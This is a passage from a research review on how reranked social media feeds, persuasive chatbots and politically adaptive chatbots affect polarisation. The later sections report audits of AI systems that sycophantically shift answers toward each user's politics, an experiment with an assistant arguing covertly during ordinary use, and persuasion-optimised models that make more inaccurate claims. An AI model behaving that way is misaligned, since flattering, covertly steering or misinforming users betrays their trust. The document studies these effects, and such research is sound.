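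The two effects on warmth were oddly similar in size, given how much the treatments differed in strength. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its comparison group, while the other saw 23% more. If warmth changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the first effect should have been about four times as large as the second. The added posts may have been unusually hostile, since the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding posts runs from a cooling of 0.2 points to a cooling of 4.8 points.

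Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the final version published in *Science*, reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The data released with it include ratings of both parties from before the experiment, but only of the other party from afterwards. The result is therefore a change in warmth towards opponents, and the thermometer gap might have changed by a different amount.

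Accounts differ on whether changing the feed affected how much people used the platform. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Five alternative rankings

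The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five alternative feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to an ordinary feed. Three of the five came from a competition judged by academics who also co-wrote the study, one of whom helped to build a winning entry. The team chose the other two, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Jigsaw paid part of their cost.

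One of the Jigsaw rankings moved up posts and comments with constructive qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other also moved divisive and toxic ones down, using the formula

score = C − ½D − ½T

C is a post's average score for six constructive qualities, D is its score for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is its score for toxicity, such as insults and threats. If two invented posts about a strike each had a C of 0.6, a ranking based on C alone would treat them as equal. But a civil post with a D of 0.2 and a T of 0.1 would score 0.45 overall, while one that insults the strikers, with a D of 0.4 and a T of 0.8, would score 0.

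Another alternative replaced political posts with bridging content, meaning posts that people on both political sides are likely to value. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find each post, and did the same for an average Democrat. The lower rating became the post's score, and a post needed a score of at least 3 to qualify. A post rated 5 for one party and 2 for the other would therefore fail.

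The table gives each ranking's effects. The experience index combines answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful on a platform or seen something there that they considered bad for the world.

| Ranking | Polarisation index (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
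| Political posts replaced with ones that defy stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Political posts replaced with bridging content | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| News added from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

\* Statistically significant (p < 0.05).

The news outlets ranged from left to right, and their posts made up at most 15% of a person's feed. A post that defied stereotypes might show a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.

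The replacement ranking, which promoted bridging content in the strict sense by relying on approval from both sides, had the smallest effect on polarisation. The ranking that clearly reduced polarisation judged posts by their tone. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford calls the Challenge's bridging result another success for the method behind Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. But that method, like the replacement ranking, relies on approval from both sides.

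### How firm the result is

The pooled estimate of −0.027 SD has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.051 to −0.003. Stray and colleagues planned in advance to pool the five rankings, which protects against picking the best one afterwards. But a platform would have to choose a particular ranking, and the pooled estimate is little help with that. The five estimates are all in the same direction, but this is weaker support than it seems because all five rankings were compared with the same group. If that group happened to become unusually hostile, all five would look effective.

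The study had ten primary outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, ten tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The polarisation result, at around 0.02, would not pass, but the pooled decline in people's experiences would.

The better-known figure, a 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap, is less certain than the result for the index. Its interval runs from a fall of about 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1, so it is not significant at the usual threshold.

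People seem to have become warmer towards the other party (by 0.025 SD) and cooler towards their own (by 0.028 SD), though neither change alone is significant. If the 1.5-point narrowing of the gap divides in the same proportion, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 points, a third of what Piccardi and colleagues found. The rest came from people liking their own party less, which is not obviously an improvement. People who had become disillusioned with politics would also score as less polarised, but general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which is evidence against that interpretation.

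Participants also received less treatment than the experiment's six months suggest. The two Jigsaw rankings began in early September and the others in October, so by the last survey, in January, people had used an altered feed for three to four and a half months. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, compared with 5,700 in the week before the election, when some of the rankings had been running for a month or less. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people with only a few weeks of treatment. The treatment and comparison groups answered at similar rates, so the drop in responses probably didn't bias the comparison.

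The extension also worked only on desktop computers. Participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on desktop, while half of them reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Most of their scrolling must have been in feeds that the researchers couldn't alter. This would tend to hide an effect, and Stray and colleagues reasonably expect that changing feeds on phones too would produce a larger one.

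The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or news knowledge. Surveys inside the feed also detected no change in feelings towards the other party, although that question received only 2,721 answers. The team's newsletter, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, describes 0.03 SD as a small change.

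### What the rankings cost

A platform considering such a ranking would want to know whether it would reduce use. The pooled rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). Total time on the three sites fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which is not quite statistically significant.

X's own ranking apparently didn't keep these people on the platform for as long as it could have. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. Replacing political posts with bridging content is a counterexample, since it cut time on X by half a minute a day and did little to reduce polarisation.

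Adding news reduced polarisation the most, but also worsened people's reported experiences the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, and that posts contradicting a person's assumptions can be unpleasant. The most promising ranking on these results moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down. It reduced polarisation about as much as the news ranking, increased time on X, and did not significantly worsen people's experiences.

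### Misjudging what others think

A feed could also make people hostile by giving them a false idea of what others think. If a few very active accounts produce most of the insults, and the ranking favours their posts, readers may think the insults reflect how most people feel.

William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and ten co-authors tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, one ranked posts by engagement, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

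Engagement-based ranking increased political content and moral outrage by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also led people to see their own network as more hostile to the other side. The feed that limited extreme users contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more.

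The two university accounts give opposite directions for the error that engagement-based ranking caused. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Brady's business school, reports that users thought their network less tolerant of toxicity than it was. The Kellogg version is more plausible because both accounts call the result surprising, and people who saw more toxic posts could be expected to conclude that others approved of them. Brady suggests that people also saw the arguments such posts provoke and took these as a sign of disapproval.

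Neither account reports whether people's own feelings about the other party changed. Studies of redesigned feeds often leave this out. According to a 2026 review, *Consensus or conflict*, they mostly measure what the system recommends and what people see. In the Challenge, posts that defied stereotypes were included to correct false impressions, but they had no significant effect on polarisation or on how much violence people thought the other side would support. Bluesky also leans left, so its users are judging the mood of a mostly one-sided network.

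### Posts from the other side

Other experiments changed the political balance of a feed. In a 2021 field experiment, Ro'ee Levy asked social media users to subscribe to news outlets that opposed their views. Stray and colleagues report that this reduced polarisation by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 points on the thermometer, close to the result for their own news ranking. But Piccardi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and co-authors in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Liu and colleagues found no detectable polarising effect when they made YouTube-style recommendations more partisan.

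These results make more sense if the manner of a post matters as well as the political side it takes. News from an opposing outlet may explain the other party's reasons fairly, while a post by an opposing politician may insult the reader. A video can argue strongly for one side of an issue without attacking anyone. This is only a partial explanation, because none of the three experiments varied manner and side separately.

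### Why these changes had an effect

The Challenge's result conflicts less with the null results from Facebook and X than it seems to. The estimates from Facebook in 2020, and from turning on X's algorithm in 2023, had margins of error of about ±0.03 SD, so those experiments could have missed an effect of 0.027 SD.

The two-point effect on X is harder to reconcile with the other results, probably because the treatment was so specific. Piccardi and colleagues hid nine-tenths of the hostile political posts and left nearly everything else in place. The 2020 experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources also moved down their non-political posts, such as holiday photographs, and many of their political posts may have been civil. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others from the accounts a person follows.

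The treatment was also intensive. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, told them to use X only in the browser, and reminded them daily to visit. Participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X, about five times as long as the Challenge's participants spent on three sites. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, when any short-lived irritation would still have affected the answers. The difference in intensity may be why a week on X had a larger effect than months of the Challenge.

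It is less clear why adding news reduced polarisation. The news ranking removed no hostile posts, and the added news, at 15% of the feed, would have diluted them only slightly, for example from 10% of posts to 8.5%. People also didn't become better at recognising true news stories. They may have come to see politics as less of a fight, but the study didn't test this.

Neither experiment can show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because participants' friends and the accounts they followed were still posting under the ordinary algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. But creators might also learn to write posts that score well without being any fairer to the other side.

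### Who decides what counts as constructive

A ranking designed to reduce hostility is meant to change how people feel about politics, and most of them may not notice it. Participants in these experiments agreed to have their feeds altered, though those in the Challenge were told in the recruitment survey only of "small changes to which content you see" and an effort to improve the user experience. A platform could make the same changes for everyone without asking. It could also use the same method to increase hostility, as Piccardi and colleagues did for a week with some of their participants. They defend this by noting that they added only posts that were already on X.

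The designers most often answer, correctly, that existing feeds already influence people. Milli and colleagues found that the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made readers feel worse about their political opponents, so keeping that algorithm is not a neutral choice. But this does not show that researchers or companies are entitled to choose its replacement.

Stray and colleagues also say they want "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. Software has difficulty telling the two forms apart. Their formula counts moral outrage against a post, but outrage is sometimes deserved, for instance when an official ignores a court order. The software Piccardi and colleagues used had to judge whether a post was rejecting facts because they favoured the other side, and partisans will often dispute that judgement. It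 classed 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats'. That may reflect a real difference in the posts, but Republicans would have some reason to ask who defined hostility.

Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, stresses in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team did not remove any posts, partly because of concerns about censorship. A determined user could still scroll down to a demoted post, but most people will never see a post that falls 200 places. Two of the Challenge's rankings went further and replaced political posts, including posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

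Brady argues that a feed should represent its users fairly. He told Kellogg Insight that his team had not decided which content was good or bad, and had only reduced the influence of extreme users. That principle is easier to defend to both parties than a list of virtues, because nobody has a strong claim to be heard more often than everyone else. But someone still has to define an extreme user, and Northwestern describes the algorithm as making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, which involves judgements about content.

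The strongest answer to the objection to hidden influence is to let people choose their own feed. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, have built MySky, a Bluesky feed that lets users see and change how it ranks posts (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). It ranks posts partly by whether they are constructive, and angry posts can qualify (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. Choice avoids most of the objection, but people who enjoy attacks on the other party have the least reason to choose such a feed.

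## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

In most experiments with chatbots, researchers instruct a model to argue for a political position, then measure whether people move towards it. This is a more direct approach than in the feed experiments, which changed which posts people saw. Right after a conversation, opinions often shift by more than in any of the feed experiments. Giving the model information about the person adds little to the shift, and there is almost no shift when the arguments come up in passing during ordinary use.

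### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest tests. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 adults in the UK gave 76,977 sets of answers, as many took part more than once. They rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about an issue, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. For each conversation, the researchers instructed the model to argue for one of 707 positions. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

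Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on average towards the model's position. People who initially disagreed with that position, and so had further to move, shifted 15.2 points. The back-and-forth contributed to the effect, as a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Engagement-based ranking works in much the same way, except that it ranks posts by how likely they are to get a reaction.

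Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive from several candidates added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open models achieved without this method. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points over their original 9.8, perhaps because their replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from. Training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. With the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information, the average shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first.

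Newer models are also persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most and the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, so the experiment compares two tools a campaign might use without matching the amount of argument in each. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than a group of skilled people that included four world debating champions.

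### Candidates

People may hold firmer views on a presidential candidate than on most policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The table shows how far apart the ratings were afterwards between people who heard the case for one candidate and those who heard the case for the other.

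| Election | Gap in preference (95% interval) | Gap when the chatbot avoided facts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 points |

The two groups moved in opposite directions, so each moved only about half the difference between them. In Canada, for instance, one chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and the other moved people 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre.

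The American effect was probably small because people's views of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were already settled. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which few people had probably thought about for long. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for it and those who heard the case against it differed by 22.7 points.

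Even the American effect is large by the standards of campaigning. The pro-Harris conversations raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump conversations raised Trump's share by 1.4. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. But people stated their voting intentions minutes after the conversation, and some may have changed their minds again before voting.

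### How much of the shift lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from their first experiment again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a shift of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

Lin and colleagues followed up with their American participants after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference had lasted. They got this figure by relating each person's later change to their immediate change. This correlation shows that people whose preferences changed at first tended to keep some of that change, but it doesn't compare the two randomly assigned groups. When the researchers compared the groups, the gap was 26% of its original size, or about three-quarters of a point, and they could not distinguish it from zero. The sample was too small to detect an effect of that size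 reliably. The evidence that chatbots change views for at least a month is therefore firmer for issues than for candidates.

### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to present facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, 27% more. Appealing to listeners' moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, two techniques that human campaigners use, each did worse than the basic instruction to persuade.

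The researchers also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between versions. This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the instructions changed the chatbots' style as well as the number of claims. But the effects in Canada and Poland fell by more than half when the chatbot avoided facts, which makes that explanation more likely.

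Asking a chatbot for more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. When Chen and colleagues reused the same instruction, it slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17 percentage points to 13. Models tend to offer plenty of facts without being asked, so an instruction to add more could easily make some models' responses tedious.

The chatbots were also less accurate when they made more claims. In the UK experiments, 81% of claims were accurate according to an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all versions.

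The errors don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose but it did not become more persuasive. This suggests that a more accurate chatbot need not be less persuasive. The errors may occur because a model that has to make 25 points for one side of an argument runs out of true ones. People who talk to the most persuasive versions will still come away with more false beliefs.

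Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stay truthful. This pattern appeared in all three countries and with different models.

### Information about the user

A chatbot that stores notes on its users could, in principle, choose the argument most likely to persuade each one. Researchers disagree about how much such tailoring helps. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a substantial benefit in short online debates, while Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found a small one for political messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were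 not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a real but tiny gain, and they cite an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts among the studies with limited or no evidence of one.

The studies gave the models different information and made different comparisons.

| Study | Information about the person | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party | GPT-4 without these facts | Odds of greater agreement about 1.5 times as high |
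| Matz and colleagues | Political ideology | Messages written for the opposite ideology | Messages rated more persuasive; about $2 more donated out of $100 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | View on the issue and reasons for it, in some versions with nine facts such as age and party | The same models without it | 0.43 points more, on a base of 8.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, in Poland | Stated political preferences | A chatbot without personalisation | Gap of 9.9 points instead of 8.4, not a significant difference |

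Matz and colleagues compared messages that matched a person's ideology with messages that clashed with it. The matching messages' advantage may have come from the match itself, or the clashing messages may have put people off, in which case a generic message would have done just as well as a matching one. Participants rated how persuasive the messages were, which doesn't show whether the messages changed their minds.

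Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Their best-known figure, an 81% increase in the odds of greater agreement, compares GPT-4 with personal information to human opponents without it, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people even without personalisation. The table compares GPT-4 with and without the information, which isolates the effect of personalisation. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). Each version of GPT-4 had 150 debates, and studies of that size can detect only large effects, so those that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of conversations, enough to measure a gain from personalisation of less than half a point.

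The format may also have mattered. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A model that can make only a few points may gain more from choosing the right ones than a model that can make twenty.

People also reveal things about themselves in a longer conversation. If someone objects that a higher minimum wage would close her brother's restaurant, the chatbot can answer that objection without any stored information about her. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore what stored information adds when the model can already respond to what the person says. Another explanation, from Hackenburg and colleagues, is that personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and in their data people mostly responded alike.

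Personalisation can look more effective than it is when every participant gets it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a post-hoc analysis of three experiments ranked personalisation as the best strategy, but the advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment that included a group without it.

A few demographic facts tell a chatbot less about a user than months of conversation do. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which users saw a chatbot with access to their previous chats as more of a friend and less of a tool. People may be more willing to take political advice from a friend, but the finding is about how users saw the chatbot, not whether it changed their politics.

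### A familiar assistant in ordinary use

In survey experiments, people receive money to discuss a topic that someone else has chosen. They usually know that they are talking to an AI, and in the election experiments they also knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They may resist persuasion because of this, or give the answer they think the researchers want.

Participants also hear only one side. In a real campaign, a Canadian voter might talk to chatbots for both Carney and Poilievre. Since each chatbot moved people about 5 points toward its candidate, talking to both might leave her views roughly unchanged.

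Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences from it. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the experiment.

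For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or personal finances. The other participants used an unmodified assistant. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income as part of a survey.

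The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The covert arguments seldom came up, and after five weeks only a third of the treatment group had encountered one. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the assistant, and by the end 60% had seen basic income mentioned. But low exposure explains only part of the difference between the effects of the covert and open conversations. Among people who received an argument because of the treatment, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about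 basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, so it gave people much less to think about.

The assistant could persuade people on some subjects. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to it about social media and instructed it to present social media favourably to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

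The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because no group used an assistant that lacked the participants' preferences and past conversations. It shows that brief, covert arguments did not have a large effect even after participants had used the assistant for eight weeks. People who trusted the assistant more before the treatment seemed to be persuaded slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance.

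The treatment group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it, with each difference a little over 0.1 SD. A company whose assistant argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but would also be more likely to lose customers or attract attention.

A determined company might still achieve more. It could train a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions, and it would not have told users they were in a study. On the other hand, the researchers chose basic income because most people's views on it are not firm, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Without payment, politics may come up rarely. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, in which elections or voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations in late September 2026,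 weeks before the midterms.

### Feelings towards the other side

Most of these experiments measured opinions and not hostility. Lin and colleagues measured both, using feeling thermometers before and after the conversations.

In the United States, the chatbots changed people's preferences between the candidates but had no detectable effect on their feelings about the parties. Afterwards, the difference in ratings of Democrats between people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Their ratings of Republicans differed by 0.3 points, which was also not statistically significant.

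In Canada and Poland, the chatbots changed people's feelings as well as their preferences. Canadians whose chatbot argued for Poilievre rated his Conservatives 3.9 points warmer than those whose chatbot argued for Carney, while arguments for Carney made people 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals. Poles were asked about the candidates' voters, which comes closer to measuring affective polarisation. Those whose chatbot argued for Rafał Trzaskowski rated his voters 5.1 points warmer than those whose chatbot argued for Karol Nawrocki, and the corresponding difference for Nawrocki's voters was 4.5 points.

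These figures compare people who heard opposite arguments, so the difference could arise because one chatbot warmed people, the other cooled them, or both. The effect on hostility also depends on who talks to which chatbot. Hearing the case for Carney makes a Conservative less polarised if it warms them to Liberals, but makes a Liberal more polarised if it warms them to Liberals even further.

There is a hint that hearing from the other side reduces hostility towards it. The difference in warmth towards the Canadian Conservatives was about 7 points among people who started one standard deviation colder than average towards them, but only about 1 point among those who started one standard deviation warmer. The researchers found no such pattern for the Liberals or in Poland. They also randomly assigned the side each person heard, whereas people who choose their own chatbot, or use one that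 tends to agree with them, may mostly hear the case for their own side.

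## Chatbots that adapt to the politics of their users

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots which position to argue for. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, but recent audits have found that some still give Democrats and Republicans somewhat different answers to the same question. How this affects people is less clear, and there is also evidence that chatbots can make partisans less hostile or bring their opinions closer together.

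### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Fewer use them for politics, though estimates depend heavily on the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, cites one survey in which 8% of adults had used AI for election information and another in which 40% had. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of voters in a May poll of 1,892 people planned to get political information from chatbots.

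### The same question with memory on and off

The Princeton group audited ChatGPT from 31 October to 3 November 2026, the last days of the midterm campaign. It recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. A browser extension sent them through each participant's own account, so ChatGPT could draw on that person's real conversations. Most chatbot audits instead send questions through a developer's interface, where the model has no information about the person asking.

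The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, even when nothing else changes. For example, if an answer with memory and an answer without it differ by 0.6 points of partisan slant on average, but two answers with the same setting already differ by 0.5 points, memory accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference.

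Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Changing the memory setting made answers differ by 0.12 SD (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than repeating the question did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. If this shift were the same size for both parties' supporters, a Democrat and a Republican would get answers about 0.2 SD further apart with memory than without it.

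The scores in the group's two published examples changed much more than that. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and a more balanced 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 without memory. With memory, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

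The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The slant seems to have come mostly from what the answers emphasised, which would be hard to notice for a user who sees only one version.

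These results are preliminary, and the group says the numbers may change as it refines its methods. The comparison misses some personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit also did not measure whether the answers influenced anyone. When chatbots openly argued for a candidate in the 2024 presidential race, people's preferences moved by only a point or two, so a tilt this small would probably have very little effect in a single conversation.

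### Adaptation within a conversation

People often reveal their politics in the conversation itself. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested how six AI systems respond when users do this, using 7,500 scripted conversations. The simulated users were identical except for their randomly assigned views. Each discussed a topic and expressed a view on it over seven messages, then asked the system a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a clear answer.

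On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shifted its position towards the user's, whichever side the user was on. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own view to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else, but it did not adapt that view to theirs. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, adapted to the views of conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. It also adapted to conservatives' views on gun control, which they had not yet mentioned.

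The systems adapted much less on settled questions. Five of the six gave every user the same firm answers about climate change and Nazism. All six adapted to the user's opinion when Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza. The systems that don't adapt on abortion are therefore able to adapt, so something in their design must restrain them.

*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, found that the chatbots adapted to users even when they never stated their ideology. Language models played the users in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. These figures measure something different from Princeton's much less dramatic 0.10 SD. The Princeton participants asked set questions about the election, while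 the simulated users talked at length about subjects that partisans disagree on.

### How training on ratings can reward agreement

As described earlier, developers train a second model to predict people's ratings, then adjust the chatbot to earn higher ones. In the process that Timoneda describes, the chatbot writes between four and nine answers to a prompt and people rank them from best to worst. The second model, called a reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score. In the usual version, the developer fits the scores to this equation:

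chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In an invented example, answer A defends a Democratic policy and answer B criticises it. The answers are equally accurate and well written, but 80% of Democratic raters prefer A, compared with 20% of Republican raters.

| Raters | Share who prefer A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% Democrats, 10% Republicans | 74% | +1.05 |
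| Half and half | 50% | 0 |
| 10% Democrats, 90% Republicans | 26% | −1.05 |

If most raters are Democrats, training pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, although nobody asked for a partisan chatbot. A balanced group of raters removes that push but does not stop the chatbot from adapting to individual users. If users rate their own conversations and reveal their politics in them, the reward model can learn that A scores 1.39 higher than B when the user sounds like a Democrat and 1.39 lower when the user sounds like a Republican. The chatbot then gets the highest scores by agreeing with each user.

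Whether this happens depends on how much raters care about agreement compared with accuracy or clarity. Timoneda cites research in which raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user. The resulting models seem unusually agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

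Developers also write rules for political questions, and these rules can counteract the ratings. Developers may apply them in training, in standing instructions to the model or in filters on its answers. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these methods makes a chatbot refuse to discuss abortion while still agreeing with users on less contentious topics.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people's views

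Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the ordinary version, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

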